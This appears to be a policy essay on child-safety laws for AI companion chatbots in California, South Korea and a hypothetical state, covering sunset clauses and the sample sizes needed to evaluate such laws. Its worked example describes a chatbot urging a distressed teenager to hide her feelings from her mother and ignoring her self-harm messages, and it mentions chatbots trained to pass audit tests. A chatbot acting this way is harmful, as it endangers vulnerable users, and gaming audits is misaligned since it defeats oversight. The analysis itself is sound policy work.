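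In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent warning letters to a dozen websites as the removal duty began, according to Newsroom America on 20 May 2026. Four months later, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) was still telling people how to complain about platforms that ignored the deadline. The FTC does not appear to have sued anyone under the Act by then. Compliance can at least be counted, since each request has a time stamp and each image is either removed within 48 hours or not, but the Act doesn't require platforms to publish those figures.

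Starting in July 2027, SB 243 will require companies to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred a user to a crisis service in the previous year, and the office will publish the data. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project called the delay "an unacceptably long wait". ArcaMax reports that several child-safety groups withdrew their support for the bill shortly before it passed.

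The report's contents are a bigger problem than the date. If a company's referrals rise from 10,000 to 20,000, more of its users may be in distress, its detection may have improved, or it may have twice as many users. A reader would need the number of users to tell these explanations apart. Under SB 243, the reports "shall include only the information listed", and the list includes neither the number of users nor the number of minors. Legislators presumably wanted to protect privacy, but a total number of users would not identify anyone.

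Adam's Law requires much more checking. Companies must assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially changed chatbot, and from January 2028 they must test every two years whether real children and parents can find and use the safety features. Independent audits start by 2029, but they cover only whether a company has followed the law, not whether children are better off. The full reports are confidential when the attorney general obtains them, so researchers will see only summaries. Companies with revenue below $500 million need no audit until 2032.

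The drafters also seem to have left a six-month gap in protections for minors. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, including the reminders and the measures against sexual content. Under California's usual rule, the deletion takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the replacement duties start on 1 July. Read literally, the two laws give minors only the general protections in between. The crisis protocol remains in force throughout, which limits the harm. The slip is surprising in a bill that was negotiated for months and passed the state Senate by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, published by Senator Padilla's office.

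None of the Californian or federal measures has an expiry date, but Congress could end the state laws for reasons unrelated to how well they work. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September 2026 that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. The GUARD Act would instead let states keep their own protections. Another bill, described in *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (Ripon Advance, 2026), would set national rules on safety, privacy and parental tools. If the override passes first, nobody may learn whether two hours a day was a sensible limit.

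### A broad law with no single scandal

South Korea took the opposite approach with the AI Basic Act. Lawmakers started on it in July 2020, merged 19 bills and passed the result on 26 December 2024. It came into force on 22 January 2026. Scandals occurred during that time, such as the one over the chatbot iLuda, which its makers suspended in 2021, soon after its launch, because it had made racist remarks. But the Act's main purposes were to promote the industry and set general rules for it, and no single case determined its contents.

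The Act's scope was unclear despite the long preparation. The Act puts extra duties on "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights, in fields such as health care, hiring and loans. Companies asked from the start which systems that meant. According to Lee's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), the Science Ministry missed its own June 2025 deadline for draft rules. The draft it released in September left the ministry to judge each system by its use and risks. It also added a category of "high-performance" AI for systems above a computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so one system could fall under two sets of rules. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* objects that the amount of computing used in training doesn't reliably predict risk, and that the definition of an AI system is broad enough to include ordinary statistical software.

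The government responded to the uncertainty by imposing no fines for at least a year after the Act took effect, and the maximum fine is only 30 million won, about 20,000 dollars. A company that misjudges its category in 2026 therefore loses little, which removes much of the pressure that drove Sony to shut children out in 2011. Still, in a December 2025 survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups, 98 percent did not feel ready to comply. Financial News' *As the 'AI Basic Act' Becomes the First in the World* (2026), a newspaper editorial, reports companies' fear that a finding against them would ruin their reputation even without a fine. It also predicts that the rules will bind Korean firms but largely fail to reach foreign ones. Korean game companies made the same complaint about the curfew.

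Civil society groups think the Act does too little. In January 2026 Grok was turning ordinary photographs into sexually explicit ones. Lee points out that under the Act, xAI would only have to watermark such images and could be fined for not doing so. A watermark doesn't help the person pictured, so victims have to rely on the deepfake offences, which the Assembly had strengthened in a single month after a scandal. For this harm, the narrow deepfake law protects victims better than the general Act, which took longer to pass. Still, a grace period and a published draft would have helped Sony and its young customers much more in 2011.

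### Where games and AI part company

Companion chatbots resemble online games in the ways that caused the curfew most trouble. The products change faster than statutes, users can switch to a service that the rules miss, and companies cannot easily tell a child from an adult. According to staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, OpenAI and the advocacy group Common Sense Media prepared a ballot measure on chatbots. They halted it after child-safety and civil society groups said that the ordinary legislative process was better, and SB 1119 took up much of the framework. Californian ballot measures are usually hard for legislators to amend later, which would have been a serious drawback for rules on such a new product.

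Deepfakes are a much poorer match. Many children gamed late at night and most came to no obvious harm, so the curfew had to restrict everyone under 16 to reach a minority. A sexual deepfake has a particular victim, who knows what happened and can complain. The authorities can act on that complaint without checking anyone's age or limiting anyone who did nothing wrong. Switching products also matters less. A boy who makes such an image of a classmate commits the same offence whichever program he uses, whereas a Korean child who moved from a PC game to a phone game was no longer covered by the curfew.

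Long hours with a chatbot may be harmful in the diffuse way that people feared from games, and the evidence for that could turn out just as weak. But chatbots also do specific things to specific users, and companies can change that behavior. Adam's Law lists many things that companies must try to stop chatbots from doing when the user is a child, including claiming to be conscious or human, expressing romantic interest, discouraging the child from confiding in an adult, and suggesting that the child come back often. The curfew had no comparable rules for game design. Game companies could have redesigned the rewards that kept children playing past midnight, but the Assembly restricted only the hours of play.

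Rules about conduct bring their own difficulties. Companies train a chatbot's behaviour instead of writing it line by line, so they can make bad answers rarer but can't rule them out. Some items on the list, such as praise that is "disproportionate to the context", will be hard to judge consistently. Rules about what a chatbot may write also invite challenges under the US Constitution's protection of speech. California lost a similar case in 2011 over violent games.

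Rules about conduct, however, are easier to test. Suicides among teenagers are rare enough that a law could prevent several in a year without visibly changing a state's statistics, just as an extra hour's sleep for a few thousand Korean children would not have shown up in the national average. But an auditor can test how a chatbot responds to a child in crisis by posing as one thousands of times, before and after the company changes the system. This would show within days whether the company had fixed the behaviour, though not how many children the change had helped. The Korean government never had a test of the curfew that was nearly as quick.

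## Drafting an AI law quickly: a worked example

In this hypothetical case, a 14-year-old girl is hospitalized after five months of late-night conversations with a companion chatbot. Her parents publish the transcripts, which show that the chatbot urged her to hide her unhappiness from her mother. When she wrote about harming herself, it kept chatting and never mentioned a crisis line. She recovers. The story leads the news for a week, and her state's legislature promises a law within 90 days.

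The state has 400,000 residents aged 13 to 17, of whom 240,000 are under 16. Half of the 400,000 use companion chatbots. All figures for this state are invented, but its drafters face the same decisions as real drafters.

### Whether to act within 90 days

The best-developed case for waiting comes from financial regulation. In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014), Yale law professor Romano argues that Congress passes most of its major financial laws in a crisis, when it knows least about what went wrong. Romano's *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* condenses the argument into four steps: a crisis forces a law through before anyone understands the crisis, legislators therefore adopt ready-made proposals that fit the problem badly, the resulting law is flawed, and the political system makes the flaws very hard to remove.

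Her clearest example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after a run of accounting scandals. It required an outside auditor to vouch for every public company's internal controls, a rule the drafters had taken from a 1991 banking statute. Nobody worked out what it would cost a small manufacturer, and Congress took eight years to exempt the smallest firms. Korea's curfew followed much the same course, since the shutdown bills were already in committee when the Suwon couple's arrest made gaming a national concern.

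In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Kuran and Sunstein explain why the pressure to act can exceed what the facts justify. People judge how likely a danger is by how easily they can recall an example. Once a vivid case is in the news, many who know little about the risk adopt what others seem to believe, and some who privately doubt it keep quiet to avoid disapproval. Each public statement makes the danger seem more plausible to the next person. In the imagined state, a member who thinks a chatbot ban would do little good has to say so in front of the girl's parents. Kuran and Sunstein propose safeguards such as peer review of risk claims, cost-benefit analysis and a public database of scientific findings.

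They do not treat every such cascade as a mistake, because some overcome public indifference to a long-neglected problem. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, add that the same mental shortcut can lead people to do nothing when no vivid event comes to mind. People can therefore misjudge risks in quiet years too.

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, thinks waiting is the greater danger. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, Coffee (2012) observes that investors are numerous, scattered and badly organised, so in ordinary years small, well-funded industry groups shape the law. A crisis briefly makes it worthwhile for a politician to organise everyone else. Afterwards enforcement weakens and legislators gradually undo the reform, a cycle he calls the "Regulatory Sine Curve". He accepts that crisis laws have flaws but says later revisions usually remove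 them quickly.

Parents are about as scattered as investors, while chatbot companies employ lobbyists in every legislative session. If the imagined legislature waits two years for research, only the companies may still be paying attention when it votes.

Romano replies that financial reform also has organised supporters, including labour unions, public pension funds and plaintiffs' lawyers, who remain active in calm years. She adds that the eight-year wait over auditors was not quick. Child-safety groups are a weaker counterweight than unions, so Coffee's account of who wins in ordinary years probably applies quite well to chatbots. But the curfew does not support his confidence that flaws soon disappear, because it lasted ten years and the industry's lobbying never weakened it.

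Gersen (2007) argues in *Temporary Legislation* that politicians often cannot resist public pressure after a frightening event, and perhaps should not. But they can act without committing to a permanent law by including a sunset clause, which ends the law on a fixed date unless a later legislature renews it. By then the legislature has better information and the alarm has faded. Lobbyists also have more reason to be honest, because they will face the same legislators again at renewal. An early example is the US Constitution's two-year limit on army funding, which Alexander Hamilton defended because it would force Congress to reconsider the army in public.

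Temporary law is worthwhile only where the first decision has a good chance of being wrong. Where it is probably right, Gersen notes, an expiry date adds a second round of legislative work and gives opponents a chance to kill a good policy. Uncertainty is high for AI in general, and *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that neither technologists nor policymakers can reliably predict what AI systems will be able to do. But the uncertainty varies from one clause of a law to the next. Legislators don't need three years of data to decide that a chatbot should mention a crisis line to a child who writes about self-harm. It is much less clear whether closing the chatbot at midnight would help anyone.

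The imagined legislature can therefore meet its deadline by splitting the bill, making the crisis duty permanent and putting an expiry date on any limit on children's access.

### The steps and their usual mistakes

| Step | Usual mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| State the harm and its mechanism | Aiming at the product in the headline | The rule would have changed nothing in the case that prompted it |
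| Estimate the largest possible effect | Presenting the cost of the whole problem as the benefit of the rule | Nobody can say how many children the rule would reach |
| Define coverage | Relying on a technical feature, or leaving the key term for later | Companies ask whether the law applies to them, and use grows in exempt products |
| Choose an age check | Assuming that companies know users' ages | Few registered minors, and many "adults" online late on school nights |
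| Place the duties | Making it cheapest to turn minors away | Teenagers the law never covered lose the service |
| Name a responsible body | Letting the law's champion judge its success | Review after review finds nothing to change |
| Collect baseline data | Starting to measure when the law starts | Each side quotes its own before-and-after figure |
| Set a review | Fixing a date but no test | The legislature moves the date and nothing else |

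**Harm and mechanism.** The drafters should be able to state the mechanism of harm in one sentence. Here, the transcripts show that the chatbot discouraged a distressed child from telling an adult and did not refer her to help. Her lost sleep is a second mechanism, but the evidence for it is weaker, since she may have stayed up because she was already unhappy. Writing the two separately keeps evidence for the first from being used to support the second.

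**Largest possible effect.** Suppose that 10 percent of the state's under-16s, or 24,000 children, talk to a chatbot after midnight on school nights, for 30 minutes on average. If a night-time limit stopped all of this use and the children slept instead, they would gain an average of 30 minutes of sleep, but the average for all under-16s would rise by only 3 minutes (0.10 × 30). The maximum effect of the Korean curfew was calculated the same way. A drafter who knows this in advance will not promise parents that the whole age group will be better rested, and will know to study the children who use chatbots after midnight.

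The effect of the crisis duty has to be estimated separately. If 2 percent of the 200,000 teenage users write about harming themselves in a given month, that is 4,000 teenagers. If chatbots already refer 70 percent of them to a crisis service and the duty raises that to 95 percent, another 1,000 teenagers a month get a referral. Some will ignore it, so 1,000 is also an upper limit on how many more the duty would help each month.

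**Coverage.** A Utah law on mental health chatbots shows another way to define a product by what it does for the user. It covers chatbots that a reasonable person would believe can provide therapy, but not tools that only give scripted answers or connect people to a human therapist, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025). A company cannot avoid the law by calling its product entertainment if users would reasonably believe it can provide therapy.

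Drafters with only 90 days may be tempted to leave the definition for later. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) attributes the failure of Canada's proposed AI act partly to a deferred definition. The act was meant to govern "high impact systems", but the term depended on regulations that did not yet exist.

The drafters should also list what children would use instead if the covered product closed at midnight. For the girl in the example, the list includes a general assistant, a character in a video game, an app run from abroad and a model on her own laptop. The bill can cover only the first two, so the survey should include questions about the others.

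**Age check.** The state has about 2 million adult chatbot users. If companies must check identity documents, ten adults will have to show theirs for every teenager the check identifies. If companies instead estimate age from a face or from behaviour, and wrongly class 5 percent of adults as minors, 100,000 adults lose part of the service, a number equal to half its teenage users. The simplest way to protect privacy is to apply as many duties as possible to everyone, so that they need no age check. The crisis duty can work this way, because a distressed 30-year-old should get a referral too. Only the night-time limit then depends on age, and for that a signal from the child's own device is accurate enough to be worth trying.

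The bill could regulate the chatbot's design, limit children's access to it, or give parents controls. The transcripts support design duties most directly. Parental controls reach few children if a parent has to switch them on, as with Korea's Game Time Selection System. An access limit also restricts children who are doing fine, so the imagined bill makes the limit a default that parents can lift.

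Adam's Law lets companies avoid most of its duties by banning minors. The crisis duty in the imagined bill covers users of every age, so a company would gain little by banning teenagers.

**Responsible body.** *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) warns that creating a new AI agency could take years and that its rulemaking would still lag behind the technology, even though creating one would look decisive. Leaving an existing agency to settle a long list of questions can also cause delays. Romano counts 400 rules that the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required US regulators to write, and a year later they had missed 104 deadlines. She suspects that legislators like this arrangement because the agency takes the blame if the policy fails.

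Under the imagined bill, the state's consumer protection office, which already handles complaints about companies, enforces the law and writes only one rule, on the annual list of covered services. The health department measures the law's effect on children, so neither office has to report on its own success.

### How many children the evaluation needs

The night-time limit applies only to under-16s, so the health department can compare the change in their sleep with the change among 16- and 17-year-olds. This difference-in-differences design uses one survey of both groups before the limit takes effect and one after.

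If each cell has *n* children and sleep has a standard deviation of σ minutes, each cell's average has a variance of σ²/*n*. The estimate adds and subtracts four such averages, so its variance is 4σ²/*n*. Its standard error, the typical size of its chance error, is therefore 2σ/√*n*.

To detect a true effect of δ minutes, the survey must be large enough for δ to stand out from that error. At 5 percent significance, the estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the survey to pass that test 80 percent of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Setting δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *n* gives:

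*n* = 4σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

With a standard deviation of 80 minutes and an effect of 3 minutes, *n* is 4 × 6,400 × 7.85 / 9, or about 22,300 children in each cell and 89,300 answers in all. In each of two surveys, the state would have to question roughly one in eleven of its under-16s and one in seven of its 16- and 17-year-olds.

That figure is also optimistic. Schools usually give such surveys to whole classes, and classmates share a start time and a homework load, so 25 of them provide less information than 25 unrelated children would. Even a slight correlation of 0.02 within each class raises the requirement by about half, to 33,000 per cell.

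The choice of which children to survey strongly affects the required sample size, because δ is squared in the formula. The 3-minute average came from 10 percent of children gaining 30 minutes each. If the survey studies only those children, the effect is ten times larger and the required sample is a hundred times smaller.

| Who is compared | Effect to detect | Children per cell | Answers in all |
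|---|---|---|---|
| All under-16s against all 16–17s | 1.5 minutes | 89,300 | 357,200 |
| All under-16s against all 16–17s | 3 minutes | 22,300 | 89,300 |
| Night-time users in each group | 15 minutes | 890 | 3,600 |
| Night-time users in each group | 30 minutes | 220 | 900 |

The 15-minute row covers the case where children spend half of the freed time on something else. If one child in ten is a night-time user, the department must survey about 8,900 children in each group to find 890. A school health survey can easily reach that many.

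The department has to identify the night-time users before the limit starts and then follow the same children. If it looked for night-time users again in the second round, it would find only those the limit had failed to stop. Choosing both age groups by the same test, at the same time, should also remove most of the drift back towards the average that distorted Kim and Lee's results for heavy players.

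The formula also helps explain why two Korean studies disagree. The health survey that Choi and colleagues used covered about 28,000 younger and 20,000 older students a year. If their sleep also had a standard deviation of 80 minutes, comparing one year with another could reliably detect only gains of about 3 minutes or more. It would have detected a true gain of 1.5 minutes only about three times in ten. So although Choi and colleagues found no change in sleep, their result doesn't contradict the gain of 1.5 minutes that Lee and colleagues found in the same survey.

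A trial would need even fewer children. Romano recommends small-scale experiments before a rule applies to everyone, and chatbot companies could turn on the night-time default for a randomly chosen half of under-16 accounts. With random assignment, the department needs only two groups and one round, so detecting a 3-minute difference takes 22,300 children in total instead of 89,300. The department also doesn't have to assume that older and younger teenagers would have followed the same trend. Some parents will object that half the children go unprotected. That would be a strong objection to a trial of the crisis duty, but it is weaker here because nobody yet knows whether a midnight limit protects children.

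An auditor who tests the crisis duty by posing as a distressed teenager needs far less data. Detecting a rise in the referral rate from 70 to 95 percent with the same significance and power takes 33 test conversations before the change and 33 after. Detecting a rise from 90 to 95 percent takes 432 before and 432 after. The auditor has to vary the conversations and keep them secret, or companies could train their chatbots to pass that particular test.

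### Baseline, review date and burden of proof

Ninety days is enough time to write the bill but not to collect a baseline. The legislature can easily get one by delaying the night-time limit. For example, the bill could pass in March, with the crisis duty starting within 60 days and the limit starting the following January. Companies would have nine months to build the default, and the school survey would run once in the autumn, before the limit starts. The department should also use any earlier surveys that asked about sleep, because relying on a single baseline round was the main weakness of the Korean studies.

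The same calendar can be used to choose a sensible expiry date. A three-year law would allow two survey rounds after the limit began, and the second would arrive just as the legislature had to vote. A five-year law would allow four. Romano suggests five to six years for financial statutes. She adds that an expiry date is not enough, since legislators will have moved on to other worries, so the statute should also set out the test the law has to pass. An independent panel with its own budget should apply the test, and both chambers should have to vote on its recommendation.

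Utah's experience suggests that she is right about the date. Its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect on 1 May 2024 and was due to lapse on 7 May 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*. A bill to extend it was introduced on 24 February 2025 and became law on 25 March, according to AGORA's *Utah S.B. 332 (Artificial Intelligence Revisions)* (2025). That bill, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025), only moved the expiry to July 2027. Legislators had not forgotten about the Act, since a separate bill in the same session amended its contents, but one year gave them very little time to learn anything.

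The statute must also settle which side loses if the evidence is unclear. Opponents need a majority to repeal a permanent law, as in Korea, while supporters need a majority to renew an expiring one. If the survey is weak, this choice could determine whether the law survives. With 2,000 children of all kinds in each cell, a true gain of 3 minutes would reach statistical significance only about 13 percent of the time. Supporters who had to prove an effect with that survey would usually fail, and opponents could call the law useless whether or not it was.

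The imagined bill therefore names the smallest gain that would justify keeping the limit, which is 15 minutes a night among children who had been using chatbots after midnight. It requires a survey large enough to detect that gain. The panel recommends renewal if the result is clearly above 15 minutes and lapse if it is clearly below. If the result is too uncertain to tell, the legislature may extend the limit once, for two years, with a new survey of a larger sample. The crisis duty, by contrast, stays unless somebody shows that it does harm.

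### Objections to an expiry date

Businesses dislike building systems for a rule that may vanish. Most major provisions of a draft federal AI bill from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would expire after three years, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that this would expose a complex system to political volatility. Romano doesn't find this worry plausible for finance. Congress created the US regulator of futures trading as a temporary agency that needs periodic renewal, and the industry kept inventing new products rapidly. Chatbot companies also revise their products every few months, so five years is a long time for them. The objection is stronger for age checks, which are expensive to build and would have no purpose if the limit lapsed. Ginsburg and colleagues, who defend temporary law as a way to try out a policy, acknowledge the expense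 of switching twice, once when the law takes effect and again when it ends.

Renewal also gives lobbyists another chance. Romano cites a dispute over whether expiry dates make laws more or less valuable to interest groups. A group may offer legislators less for a rule that might soon end, but it also has to come back and pay again. Parents who crowded the hearings after the girl's story may not return five years later, but the companies will. Romano answers that a public renewal, with hearings and a compulsory vote, is harder for one side to control than quiet negotiations with an agency. That doesn't fully answer the objection, which is the best reason not to put an expiry date on the crisis duty.

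Kysar (2011) argues that expiry dates do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Gersen concedes that better information at renewal may not matter if legislators pay less attention to a law because it is temporary. In the late 1970s, 35 American states adopted sunset reviews of their agencies, and the evidence on them is mixed. Romano judges the reviews successful on balance but admits that the studies are few and mostly qualitative. Gersen reports that the reviews were expensive and that many people saw little benefit.

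The USA PATRIOT Act is an example on the other side. Congress passed it weeks after the attacks of September 2001 and put an expiry date on some of its surveillance powers, which forced a renewal in 2006. *Vermeule on Emergency Lawmaking*, a legal blog post, cites the privacy protections added at that renewal as an example of later legislators tempering an emergency law. Romano notes that the Act was an administration bill with no legislator's name attached, and thinks drafters resist expiry dates on laws that bear their own names. A law named after an injured child would probably be even harder to let lapse, so a drafter who wants an honest review might leave the girl's name off the bill.

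Lawsuits are another risk. A company that challenges the night-time limit might get a court to suspend it for three of its five years. The law would then expire with almost no evidence collected, and the company would have benefited from the delay. The five-year period should pause while a court order suspends the limit.

### Sample wording

In plain language, the bill's scope clause could read:

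> This Act covers any AI service that talks with people and that a reasonable user could come to treat as a friend, partner or confidant. It applies on every kind of device and to companies based anywhere, if the user is in this state. A service is not exempt merely because it also does other things. Each year the consumer protection office must publish a list of services it considers covered, with its reasons, and must say which uncovered services children have moved to.

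The data clause has to start before the night-time limit does, and it should ask for totals that make the other numbers readable:

> From the day this Act is published, each company must record every week how many users it has, how many it believes are under 16 and under 18, how many hours they use the service at each time of day, and how many referrals it makes to crisis services. Every three months it must send these counts, without names or conversations, to the health department, which must publish them. With the consent of a child and a parent, approved researchers may match that child's hours of use with survey answers, and may use the matched data for nothing else.

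Utah's expiry clause, in the Utah Code's *Repeal dates* (2025), is a single line with a date in it. The imagined bill needs a longer one:

> The night-time limit ends five years after this Act passes unless the legislature renews it, but the duty to refer users to crisis services continues. Six months before the limit ends, an independent panel must report whether the limit added at least 15 minutes of sleep on school nights for under-16s who had used these services after midnight, what those under-16s did instead of using the services, and how many older users lost access. Both chambers must vote on the panel's recommendation before the limit ends. Time during which a court suspends the limit does not count towards the five years.
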